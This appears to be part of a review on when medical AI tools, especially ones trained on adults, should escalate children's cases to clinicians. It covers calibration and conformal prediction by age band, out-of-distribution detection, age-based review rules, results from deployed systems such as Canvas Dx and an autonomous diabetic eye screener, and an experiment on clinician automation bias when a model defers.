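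The cost rule has the same weakness. With a harm of 200, a review cost of 2 and a reviewer who errs on 5% of cases, the threshold is 0.94. Suppose the model reports 0.95 confidence for 100 children's X-rays but is right on only 80 of them. The system acts because, at that confidence, acting costs 0.05 × 200 = 10 and a review costs 2 + 0.05 × 200 = 12. Acting actually costs 0.20 × 200 = 40, which is 28 more per child than a review, and 20 children get a wrong output instead of the expected five. Even a generalist who errs on 15% of children's cases would be worth consulting, because that review would cost 2 + 0.15 × 200 = 32.

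An overall calibration check could miss this. If the model also reports 0.95 for 1,900 adults and is right about 1,820 of them, its accuracy across all 2,000 outputs is 95%.

### Calibration by condition and by age

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that identify 25 conditions in adult intensive care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The main model's average calibration error was about 2% over all patients but 49% among those who had the condition being predicted. The researchers conclude that a low overall figure can hide severe overconfidence about uncommon conditions.

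The 49% overstates the problem, however. If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 7% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet it answers "no" with 93% confidence for every patient who has the condition. Grouping patients by outcome therefore picks out the model's errors. The hospital knows a patient's age before the model runs, so grouping by age doesn't have this effect, and a gap between confidence and accuracy in 2-year-olds would be a real calibration failure.

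The abstention results are better evidence of a problem. Leaving out low-confidence cases should make a model better at telling patients with a condition from those without it. But the main model's AUC fell from 0.74 on all cases to an average of 0.71 across abstention thresholds. Part of the fall comes from very strict thresholds, which leave few patients with the condition to detect. Giving uncommon conditions more weight in training reduced the calibration error for patients who had them, but rarely produced a statistically significant improvement in abstention.

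Few studies have directly measured calibration in children. The results Laborie and colleagues tabulate from 20 studies are accuracy measures, such as sensitivity and overlap. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) adapted eight image models to adult chest X-rays and then tested them on children. The AUC fell from about 0.92 to 0.78, but the study did not measure calibration. Good results on adults did not reliably identify the models that held up best on children.

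*Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes confident errors by MedGemma on a handful of X-rays. One infant had a large collection of fluid around the heart, and the heart looked greatly enlarged, but the model reported a normal heart and clear lungs. It also found a swallowed object on a child's upright X-ray but missed the same object when the child was lying down and rotated. These cases show errors in fluent text, but they do not measure a gap between confidence and accuracy.

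*ASD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of models that detect autism, reports calibration by age. The best expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.005 in adults, but 0.018 in children and 0.067 in adolescents. A high ECE isn't always dangerous, though. One model had an ECE of 0.30 in adults despite classifying them all correctly, so it must have been underconfident.

The most useful measurement comes from Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*. They trained a model on biopsies from 8,421 adults to diagnose celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the small intestine. They then tested it on biopsies from 708 children at two other hospitals. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 in children and 0.005 in adults, although the adult figure is probably too low because they measured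 it on the same data they used to calibrate the model.

At a cut-off of 50%, the model missed 17 of the 86 children with celiac disease (20%), compared with 11% in adults. But it gave all 17 a probability between 10% and 50%, so a rule that escalated the study's intermediate band (10% to 65%) would have sent all of them to a pathologist. The model was highly confident in 66% of children's cases, compared with 85% of adults', and none of its 467 high-confidence outputs in children was wrong. Kompa and colleagues hoped models would behave this way on unfamiliar patients.

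The result has limits. The confidence intervals imply that only about 12 of those 467 children had celiac disease, so the result mainly shows that a confident "no" was safe. The children's average age was 13, and only 77 were 5 or younger. Intestinal tissue under a microscope may also change less with age than a chest does.

### Conformal guarantees on new patients

In a study that first appeared in 2023, Mehrtens and colleagues tested conformal prediction on cases that differed from the calibration cases. They trained networks to find tumor tissue on microscope slides from three clinics. Coverage met its target on other slides from those clinics but fell short on slides from two new ones. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the coverage. Coverage also fell short when they changed only the proportion of images that showed tumors. Children differ from adults in both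 ways, since their bodies look different and they get different diseases.

Other studies found the same weakness. In *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022), the models were less certain at an outside hospital and gave longer lists, but those lists still missed the right answer more often. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 80% to 98% on patients from the original dataset but 21% to 25% on a small sample from another dataset.

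Some methods adjust for the difference between patients. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. This works if a given input means the same thing in both groups. A heart ratio of 55% means different things in a newborn and an adult, so the method would fail here unless age was among the inputs. Weighting also can't help if the calibration set contains no newborns. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) calibrates each prediction on similar cases, which improved coverage by up to 20% on recordings of brain activity, but this method also depends on having similar cases.

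### Calibrating each age band separately

A hospital that has children's cases with known answers can fit a separate correction, such as Platt scaling, for each age band. If outputs reported at 0.95 are right 80% of the time in children under 2, the correction changes 0.95 to 0.80, which is below the 0.94 threshold, so those cases go to a human. If no corrected score in that band reaches 0.94, every case in the band goes to a human, as it would under an age rule.

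This remedy corrects the scores but does not improve their ranking, and it needs enough cases. With 100 outputs at a given confidence, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Conformal prediction can also use a separate calibration set for each group. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) credits this approach, called Mondrian conformal prediction, to Vovk and colleagues and notes that its guarantee holds exactly for groups that don't overlap. Age bands don't overlap, so they meet this condition. According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), Lu and colleagues calibrated by group to maintain coverage across demographic groups when classifying skin images.

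The minimum number of cases depends on how the method sets its cutoff. It ranks the *n* calibration cases from best to worst by how well the model did. For a 90% target, the cutoff is the result at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With eight cases, that is position 9, which doesn't exist, so the method has to list every possible answer. With nine cases, the cutoff is the worst of the nine results.

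Nine cases are enough for the guarantee but not for a dependable result. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, and the coverage it gets from its own set varies:

| Calibration cases in the age band | Standard deviation of actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 9 | 9 percentage points |
| 100 | 3 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1 percentage point |

With nine cases, the chance that actual coverage is below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With 100 cases, actual coverage will usually be between 87% and 93%.

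A hospital that also wants the guarantee for each disease needs many more cases. Five age bands and ten diseases make 50 groups, so at 100 cases per group the hospital would need 5,000 children's cases. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a hospital with that much data might do better to use it to improve the model.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another option is a separate program that measures how unusual an input is and escalates the case if the input is too far from the training data. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, built one for medical images and described it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024). A network converts each image into a set of numbers, and the detector compares these with the average for the adult training images. It flags the image if the similarity is more than three standard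 deviations from its usual value.

The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, includes a test on children's chest X-rays:

| Unfamiliar images | Correctly flagged | Familiar images correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Images other than chest X-rays | 98% | 99% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 85% | 85% |
| Chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain | 85% | 83% |

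At these rates, if a hospital had X-rays from 950 adults and 50 children, the detector would flag about 43 of the children and miss 7. It would also flag about 142 adults. Checking dates of birth would identify all 50 children and flag no adults.

The detector may not have been responding to age at all. It flagged the Spanish X-rays as often as the children's, which came from one hospital in Guangzhou, China, according to Laborie and colleagues' description of the same public dataset. Preparing the images can also remove clues that a detector needs. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested detectors on 99 children's brain scans, but first aligned the scans with adult templates to minimize differences in size.

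Detectors are more useful for differences that nobody records, such as unusual anatomy or a scan sent to the wrong program. A flag shows only that an input is unusual, and the model may still read it correctly. For example, the celiac model read children's biopsies well even though it had never trained on any.

### The case for an age rule

All the remedies that correct the confidence score need children's cases with known answers, and most hospitals don't have these for the youngest patients. A rule that hands cases to a human based on the patient's age doesn't need them. It also catches errors that a confidence rule misses, such as when software made for adults marked a normal thymus as diseased lung with a confidence score of 88%.

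A hospital that hasn't measured calibration in infants doesn't know whether outputs scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time or only 80%. In the cost example, acting on an output that is 80% reliable costs 28 more per case than reviewing it, while reviewing one that is 95% reliable costs only 2 more than acting on it. Review is therefore the better choice unless the hospital is at least 93% sure that the score is accurate.

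*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on legal liability, points out that young children can't question a wrong recommendation themselves. Requiring clinician review for patients below a certain age also produces the data that the other remedies need, because the hospital can compare each clinician's answer with the model's output.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that age only roughly indicates how much a patient differs from a model's training data. A 17-year-old's chest is nearly an adult's, and an adult with unusual anatomy can differ more from the training data than a healthy teenager does. The celiac model had an AUC of 0.99 in children aged 1 to 5, slightly higher than in those aged 6 to 10. This is a reason not to use a single cut-off at 18 for every tool. It is a weaker objection to a narrow rule, such as one for chest X-rays of children aged 2 or under, the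 group in which Shin and colleagues found most of the errors.

The shortage of reviewers is a harder problem. Muringathuparambil and colleagues, who work in South Africa, note that pneumonia is a leading infectious cause of death in children under 5 and that many regions have few radiologists. In some places, general clinicians read the X-rays or no one does. Holding back an output until a specialist reviews it could leave a child with pneumonia untreated.

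The cost rule can allow for this. If an error has a harm of 100, the reviewer errs on 5% of cases, and delay raises the cost of review to 30, the threshold falls to 0.65. An output with a true 80% chance of being right should go ahead. A strict age rule would be a mistake in that clinic, even if it made sense for the same software in a hospital with a pediatric radiologist on duty. The clinic would still need local testing, at least as much as the hospital does, to know that the figure is 80%. It could also let a nurse or general doctor act on the output immediately and have a specialist check it later, though that would not be escalation in the strict sense.

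Another objection to an age rule is that children may lose useful tools. If every child's case needs a review, hospitals save less time and companies have less reason to seek approval for use in children. This could matter soon for celiac disease, because Italy has mandated nationwide screening of children, which is likely to mean more biopsies. Under an age rule, though, reviewers can still see the tool's output, and hospitals can still use it to decide which cases to review first. Hospitals do lose time savings, which is a good reason not to make the rule permanent.

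### When an age rule should lapse

A hospital could end the rule for one tool and one age band after showing that the tool's confident outputs in that band are reliable enough. Fewer than 6% of outputs above a confidence threshold of 0.94 should be wrong. If reviewers check *n* such outputs and find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Fifty error-free outputs would therefore be enough to show a rate below about 6%, and 300 would be enough for 1%. If reviewers find any errors, the hospital needs more cases.

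The community hospital that Tranovich and colleagues studied took about 80 X-rays a year of children aged 6 and under. At that rate, collecting 50 confident outputs could take less than a year, but collecting 300 would take almost four. The celiac study found no errors in 467 high-confidence outputs, which suggests an error rate below about 0.6% for children overall. It included only 77 children aged 1 to 5, so the upper limit on the error rate for that group could not be lower than about 4%. That limit would be low enough for a threshold of 0.94 but not for one of 0.99.

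The rule should return if the software, the scanners or the mix of patients changes, since any of these can worsen calibration. Muringathuparambil and colleagues ask hospitals to track software versions and watch for patient groups in which performance falls. After the rule lapses, hospitals could watch for such falls by rechecking a random sample of automated cases in each age band.

Some age bands may never have enough cases. In *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, Sezgin and Boch (2026) call for results by age group and for clinician oversight, but they accept that data on children can be too scarce to make using a tool feasible. They argue that collecting the data should then be the priority. If no one is responsible for this, an age rule for newborns could stay in force indefinitely, even for a tool that reads their X-rays well. Hospitals could reach the required numbers sooner by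 pooling their cases, but each would still need its own smaller check, because calibration at one hospital may not hold at another.

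## Results from systems that pass uncertain cases to clinicians

Several medical AI systems already withhold an answer or call in a clinician when a case is uncertain. Their accuracy means little unless we also know what share of cases they hand over, because a system that answers only the easiest cases can be very accurate and still help few patients.

### An autism aid that often gives no result

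Canvas Dx, from Cognoa, helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose parents or doctors are worried about their development. Its algorithm combines questionnaires from a parent and a doctor with trained analysts' scoring of two short home videos. The output is positive, negative or "indeterminate", which means the system abstains. A doctor makes the diagnosis in every case.

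*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective test of the device on 425 children in six US states in 2019 and 2020. The researchers compared the device's output with a specialist's diagnosis that at least one other specialist had confirmed without seeing the output.

| Output | Children | With autism | Without autism |
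|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 78 | 63 | 15 |
| No result | 290 | 58 | 232 |
| Negative | 57 | 1 | 56 |

The device gave no result for 68% of the children. Of the results it gave, 98% of the negative results and 81% of the positive results were correct. All 15 children with a false positive had another developmental condition.

The study reports a sensitivity of 98.4%, which excludes the 58 children with autism who got no result. The device identified 63 of all 122 children with autism, or 52%. Megerian and colleagues present the 52% as what sensitivity would fall to if the device could not abstain. That assumes it would have been wrong about all 58 children, but random guessing would be right about half of them on average. The 52% is a fair measure of the share of children with autism the device identified, but not of its sensitivity if it had to give every child a result.

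They also report that 91% of the children without a result had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder, as did 90% of the children with a result. Because almost every child in the study had such a disorder, the 91% figure is little evidence that the device abstained because cases were complicated.

Cognoa set the thresholds to meet minimum accuracies agreed with the FDA, rather than by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of a review. More than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be right. The developers tried settings with different abstention rates on their training data and kept to those that met both minimums. This protects the children who get an answer, but it doesn't limit how many children the system leaves undecided.

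### Fewer abstentions in later studies

| Study | Children | No result | Positives that were right | Negatives that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six states, 2019–2020 | 425 | 68% | 63 of 78 | 56 of 57 |
| Primary care in Missouri, 2022–2023 | 80 | 48% | 40 of 40 | 2 of 2 |
| Use after launch | 254 | 37% | 92% | 98% |
| Specialist clinic in Washington, DC, 2025 | 28 | 21% | 16 of 17 | 4 of 5 |

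Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) report the Missouri results in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, and Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026) report the Washington results in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*. The review *Digital Mental Health* gives the figures for use after launch.

The accuracy figures from Missouri and Washington are probably too high, because the doctors saw the device's output before they made the diagnosis it was judged against. A doctor leaning slightly toward a different diagnosis might have gone along with the device. Cognoa sponsored the Missouri study and employs some of its authors.

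Part of the fall in abstentions comes from the mix of patients. In the first study, the device abstained on 48% of children with autism and 77% of the others, so it will abstain less wherever autism is more common. Only 29% of the children in that study had autism, compared with 60% in Missouri. Applying the first study's rates to Missouri's patients gives:

0.60 × 48% + 0.40 × 77% = 60%

The patient mix therefore explains a little under half of the drop from 68% to 48% and most of the improvement in the accuracy of positive results. If the first study's error rates applied to Missouri's patients, about 94% of positive results would be correct.

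Sohl and colleagues write that Cognoa also adjusted the thresholds after their study ended, to reduce the number of indeterminate results. In a clearance issued in April 2025, the FDA (2025) approved a plan that lets Cognoa keep adjusting the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions without applying again each time. The stated aim of the threshold changes is to give more children a result while keeping the results at least as accurate. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for this clearance. The device is on the market, but the Washington study, published in November 2026, is too small to show whether the newer settings are as accurate as the old ones. It had five negative results, one of which was for a child with autism.

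### What no result means for a family

At the first study's rates, 100 families who use the device would get about 18 positive, 13 negative and 68 indeterminate results, and about 14 of the 68 children with indeterminate results would have autism. The direct burden of trying the device is small. Parents in Missouri spent about seven minutes on the questionnaire, plus the time to film the videos. The steps after the result are a larger burden, which depends mostly on the doctor.

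When the device returns "indeterminate", a family doctor with no training in autism diagnosis will usually have to refer the child. Megerian and colleagues put the wait between a first screening and a specialist's diagnosis at up to 18 months. The family is roughly where it would have been without the device, and the parents may wrongly take "indeterminate" as reassurance. In the first study, an indeterminate result lowered the chance of autism only from 29% to 20%.

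The seven Missouri doctors had trained to diagnose autism themselves before they had the device. They reached a diagnosis for all 38 children for whom the device gave no result, 8 of whom had autism, and no child had to join a specialist's waiting list. Half of the children who received an autism diagnosis had it within about two weeks of enrolling, while nearby specialist centers reported waits of 180 to 264 days. The doctors' training may account for most of the time saved, but the study had no comparison group without the device, so it can't separate the two effects. Three of the seven doctors said the device saved them time overall, two disagreed and two weren't sure.

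In Missouri, too, the device gave results mostly to children with autism. It gave a positive result to 40 of the 48 children with autism but a negative result to only 2 of the 32 without it. The other 30 children without autism got no result, so their families could expect little more than a further appointment.

Newer versions of the report sort indeterminate results into low, moderate and high categories. In the data Cognoa used to set these categories, 5% of children in the low category had autism, 25% in the moderate and 35% in the high, according to Resnik and colleagues. A doctor can use the categories to decide whom to refer first, though most children in even the high category did not have autism.

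### Diabetic eye exams in young people

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Young people with diabetes are therefore supposed to have regular eye exams, but many don't. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested whether software could get more of them examined. In the ACCESS trial, they randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes center to two groups. In one, a staff member photographed the patient's eyes during the visit and an autonomous AI reported whether disease was present. The other group got a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered.

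All 81 patients in the AI group had their exam. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22%) had one within six months.

The system refers unreadable photographs to a specialist because the software cannot assess them. It also refers positive results, regardless of the software's confidence, because the patient may need treatment. Only the first kind of referral is escalation for uncertainty, and ACCESS did not test it because all 81 exams were readable. In an earlier study of young people by the same group, the software could read 97.5% of exams. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports a rate of 96.1% among 900 adults in the trial that led to the system's US authorization.

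The software flagged 25 of the 81 patients for disease and cleared the other 56, an automated share of 69%. A retina specialist later reviewed the photographs, which gave an estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9%. These figures imply that about 10 of the flagged patients had the disease and 15 did not. The software cleared no patient with disease, but ten cases are too few to establish a low miss rate. Sensitivity was 85.7% in the earlier study of young people.

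Of the 25 flagged patients, 16 (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the flagged patients had just been told they might have an eye disease, while the referral group had been told they were due for a check. Across the whole AI group, 16 of 81 patients saw an eye doctor, almost the same share as in the referral group. Those 16 had all been flagged for possible disease, whereas none of the 18 patients examined in the referral group had it. If the disease was as common in the referral group as in the AI group, about ten patients there had it and were not diagnosed.

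This is probably the best evidence that automation can help children, though the benefit came more from giving them access to an exam than from accuracy. The software raised more false alarms than an eye doctor would accept, but most of these patients realistically would not have had an exam without it.

Escalated cases don't always reach a clinician, as with the nine who never saw an eye doctor. Telling patients their result immediately seems to help. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a randomized trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients with a positive AI result went to their referral appointment if they heard immediately, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade the images.

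When the ACCESS results appeared in January 2024, the FDA had not cleared the system for anyone aged 21 or under. One of the trial's authors is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes the system.

### Inconclusive exams and unnecessary referrals

*Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening* (Somerville, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of AI in children's eye care and one public set of images. Several of the systems were built to refer a child whenever the result was uncertain, because a baby diagnosed late can lose their sight.

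One study compared two devices that screen for risk factors for amblyopia (poor vision in an eye that the brain has learned to ignore). In 200 children at a clinic in Alaska, the Plusoptix device gave more inconclusive results than the cheaper AI Optic, but it was clearly better at identifying the children at risk. Among those aged 4 and over, its AUC was 0.74, against 0.58 for AI Optic. A low rate of inconclusive results therefore doesn't by itself show that a device is good, since a device can achieve one by giving definite results in uncertain cases. Referring children with inconclusive results kept sensitivity up but led to more appointments.

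The price can be high. Retinopathy of prematurity is an overgrowth of blood vessels in the retinas of babies born early, and severe cases need prompt treatment. Two of the studies used smartphone images to look for it:

| Who read the images | Share of disease found | False alarms per 100 cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI, India | 100% | 41 |
| Human graders, India | 100% | 17 |
| AI, Mexico and Argentina | 93% | 45 |

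In India, the AI and the graders both found every baby who needed treatment, but the graders raised fewer than half as many false alarms. There were only 14 such cases, so the true miss rate for either could be as high as about one in five.

The system in Mexico and Argentina found disease in 77% of the individual video frames that showed it but in 93% of the babies who had it, because it combined several frames from each baby and so had several chances to flag the disease. Combining frames also gives the system more chances to flag a healthy baby by mistake. For example, if each frame from a healthy baby had a 20% chance of triggering a false alarm, and one alarm in three independent frames were enough for a referral, the chance of a needless referral would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

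False alarms can outnumber unreadable exams. If the figures from the earlier study of young people that Wolf and colleagues cite held for 1,000 young people with diabetes, 6% of whom had eye disease, the software would send about 195 to a specialist because of false alarms, about 51 because they had the disease, and about 25 because it couldn't read their photographs. Better specificity would therefore reduce the specialist's workload far more than sharper photographs would.

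Staff can resolve some unreadable images without a specialist by retaking them. This takes a minute or two and should come before any referral. In a Chinese school study that used smartphones to screen 100 children for squints and refractive errors, 87% completed the test on the first attempt and all had completed it by the second. The system in Mexico and Argentina checks image quality immediately, so staff can film again while the baby is still there.

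Published accuracy figures often exclude unreadable images. The public image set in the review contains 1,533 photographs of 68 premature babies, after its makers removed about 30 of poor quality. Testing a model on this set doesn't show how it handles the blurred images that a nurse would have to deal with. None of the diagnostic studies reported calibration, so readers can't tell whether a confidence threshold would have sent the right children to a doctor. In July 2026, Somerville and colleagues concluded that routine autonomous use in children's eye care was still premature.

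### Software that rejects X-rays

Doctors estimate a child's bone age, which is how mature the skeleton is, from an X-ray of the hand. They use it to investigate unusually fast or slow growth. Some bone-age software rejects images it classifies as unsuitable, and a radiologist then reads them as usual.

Unlike a confidence threshold, which checks the model's answer, a rejection rule of this kind checks only the image. It may reject an X-ray because the hand is at the wrong angle, but a sharp X-ray of a child with a rare bone disorder could pass and still get a wrong bone age. A hospital that relies on image rejection alone has no safeguard against that kind of error.

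Checks on image quality can fail too. Di Fabrizio, Bindi and Cobellis (2026), in *Emerging Approaches in Pediatric Surgery*, describe a study of software that measures angles on foot X-rays taken before and after surgery for flat feet. The software left a substantial share of the X-rays unanalyzed, yet it sometimes produced measurements from poor-quality images. Staff had to measure the rejected images by hand and check the accepted ones, which removes most of the time saving.

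### Risk scores and confidence scores

Studies of adult breast cancer screening have examined two ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. A 2025 study in the journal *Radiology* examined a division based on confidence, in which the AI decides alone on mammograms where its confidence is high and radiologists read the others. MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, based the division on risk. Its AI scored each mammogram for the likelihood of cancer, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

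The difference shows up most clearly at the top of the scale. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| AI's probability of cancer | Risk | Confidence | Confidence-based design | Risk-based design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Low | High | AI decides alone | One radiologist |
| 50% | High | Low | Radiologists decide | Two radiologists |
| 98% | High | High | AI decides alone | Two radiologists |

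The third woman gets the most human attention under one design and the least under the other. If the AI is overconfident, the first woman is the most concerning case, because a radiologist looks at her mammogram only under the risk-based design.

A third arrangement, like the one for normal chest X-rays, lets the software act alone only when it finds no disease. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for prostate scans in which a confident "no cancer" is final and every other scan goes to a radiologist. It cites an estimate that filtering out straightforward scans this way would cut radiologists' workload by a modest 12.5%. The paper is a legal analysis, so it does not test the system.

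Canvas Dx reports both confidence and risk for the same child. An "indeterminate" result means low confidence, and a "high" rating within that group means a risk of about 35%.

CoDoC, a Google DeepMind system, uses learning to defer instead of a fixed band of doubtful scores. It passes a case to clinicians when the AI's score is one at which clinicians did better than the AI on past cases, which may not be near the middle. If an AI is often wrong when it reports 90%, and clinicians do well on those cases, CoDoC can learn to defer at 90%.

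### Simulations and real use

Researchers tested both CoDoC and the confidence-based mammogram design on old cases for which they knew the outcome and the clinician's original reading. They counted the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the clinician's reading otherwise. This let them estimate, without putting any patient at risk, how the combination would have performed.

A simulation of this kind accounts for the difficulty of the escalated cases, because it uses the clinician's actual readings of them, but not for any change in how the clinician works. A radiologist who reads only the doubtful mammograms sees a higher proportion of cancers and few easy negatives, and knows that the software was unsure. This could make the radiologist more careful, quicker to recall patients, or more tired.

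Suppose 600 of 1,000 exams go to radiologists and contain 30 cancers, of which the radiologists originally found 27. The simulation counts those 27 as found. If the radiologists would find only 24 under the new conditions, the combined system is worse than the simulation shows, and the old data would not show the difference. Researchers have begun to test directly, through experiments, whether clinicians perform as usual on escalated cases.

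Prospective studies don't depend on assumptions about how clinicians will behave. In MASAI, radiologists read real mammograms with the AI in place, so any change in their behavior is part of the result. ACCESS also captured what patients did. A simulation on stored photographs could have estimated that the software would flag about 25 of 81 patients, but not that nine of those flagged would never see an eye doctor or that most of the comparison group would go unexamined.

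The Canvas Dx studies are prospective, but when doctors see the output before they decide, the studies can't show how often those doctors would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Blinding specialists to the output, as the first study did, measures the device more cleanly but shows less about how doctors use it. Hospitals need both kinds of study and don't have either for most children's tools.

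### What carries over from adults to children

Accuracy in adults does not reliably carry over to young people, even for the same product. The eye software had a specificity of 91% in its adult trial and about 79% in both studies of young people, or roughly 21 false alarms for every 100 healthy patients instead of 9. Image quality differed less, and the software read about as many exams in young people as in adults. Wolf and colleagues note that young patients don't need drops to widen their pupils for a usable photograph, while adults more often do.

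The ACCESS patients were 15 years old on average, and teenagers can hold still and look at a target, which premature babies can't do. The rate of readable eye images in a diabetes clinic therefore doesn't predict the rate in a neonatal unit.

The care patients would get without the software also differs. In a breast screening program with two readers, software that takes over part of the reading has to match two trained people. In ACCESS, it had to match a referral that most families did not follow up. The same error rate could be unacceptable in breast screening and a clear improvement in ACCESS. Results from well-staffed adult programs therefore tend to understate what automation could do for children who now get no exam, and they are poor grounds for removing a pediatric specialist who is already there.

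Finding enough cases is a further obstacle. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions an evaluation of another eye system on 30,405 exams in the English screening program for diabetic eye disease. As with ending an age rule, showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, and here each case has to be a baby who needs treatment for retinopathy of prematurity. The Indian study found 14 such babies among 156, so at that rate researchers would have to screen around 3,300 babies to find 300 who need treatment.

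Some of the adult designs could be used for children without waiting for such numbers. One clinician could read every child's exam and a second could read the high-risk ones, as in MASAI with mammograms. This approach doesn't depend on the software being right when it is confident. It saves less time than letting the software clear children alone, and it works only where a clinician is available to do the first reading.

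## What clinicians do with an escalated case

Simulations on past cases assume that clinicians who take over an uncertain case read it as they would if no software were involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The assumption held for only one of the two kinds of error.

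### An experiment with hidden predictions

The clinicians chose treatments in an online survey based on 45 real cases of adults in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. They are treated with antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively, so the clinicians had to decide in each case whether to give each of the three treatments. The AI model gave each cause a separate score from 0 to 100.

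Every clinician began with three cases without AI. Jabbour and colleagues then randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups for six more cases. One group of 125 saw all the model's scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers had chosen to hide. Before continuing, this second group had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition.

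The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 scores to hide. The model was right on only about 10% of those 28. The table shows what clinicians did about the 28 conditions with hidden scores.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
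| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows don't add up exactly.

Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, an effect of automation bias. When the AI deferred and hid those scores, accuracy recovered by five points. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance. So could the five-point gain, because the researchers tested each AI group only against the cases without AI. Clinicians left out 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they had no AI and 42 when the AI deferred, a statistically significant rise in false negatives. Unneeded treatments returned to their usual level.

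Hiding bad advice therefore eliminated the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. A simulation would have estimated the false negative rate at 31% and left out about a quarter of the missed treatments, so the reviewer's error rate (*h* in the cost rule) has to be measured in clinicians who know that the software has deferred. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure. The same is probably true of bacterial pneumonia in small children, where missing a course of antibiotics is usually worse than giving an unnecessary one.

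A hospital couldn't choose what to hide this way, because it wouldn't know the true diagnosis in advance. The experiment measures how people respond to a deferral, not how well a confidence score works. A system that relied on a real confidence score would show some confident errors and hide many correct outputs. Only about 11% of the outputs hidden in the experiment were right, whereas more than half of RBfracture's doubtful findings on the Zurich elbow X-rays were real fractures. Hiding such findings would take away useful help, so a real system would probably recover less accuracy than this one did.

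### Why clinicians undertreated

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" as a weak "no", despite the check at the start, or the scores that stayed on the screen may have drawn their attention. Psychologists call the second effect availability bias. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia has heart failure in mind when choosing the treatment.

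Making clinicians consider every condition did not solve the problem in the survey. Participants had to rate the likelihood of all three causes before they chose a treatment, and they still left out more treatments. Hiding all of the AI's output may work better than hiding part of it. Jabbour and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues of a wildlife conservation task. People in that study saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong outputs. For a young child, this favors withholding the whole output over showing two findings and hiding the third. A hospital that combined an age rule with abstention would do that. Nobody has tested either version on children's cases.

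The effect may also fade with practice. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, the false negative rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI deferred. Among the 78 who had used one, it rose from 35% to 37%, and their accuracy recovered fully. The experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference. Medical training is unlikely to explain it, because the rate rose by about the same amount in physicians (11 points) as in nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points). The study was too small to test differences between subgroups, and the researchers present these figures as exploratory. If practice does help, general hospitals have a problem, because a doctor who sees few children will seldom get a deferral about one.

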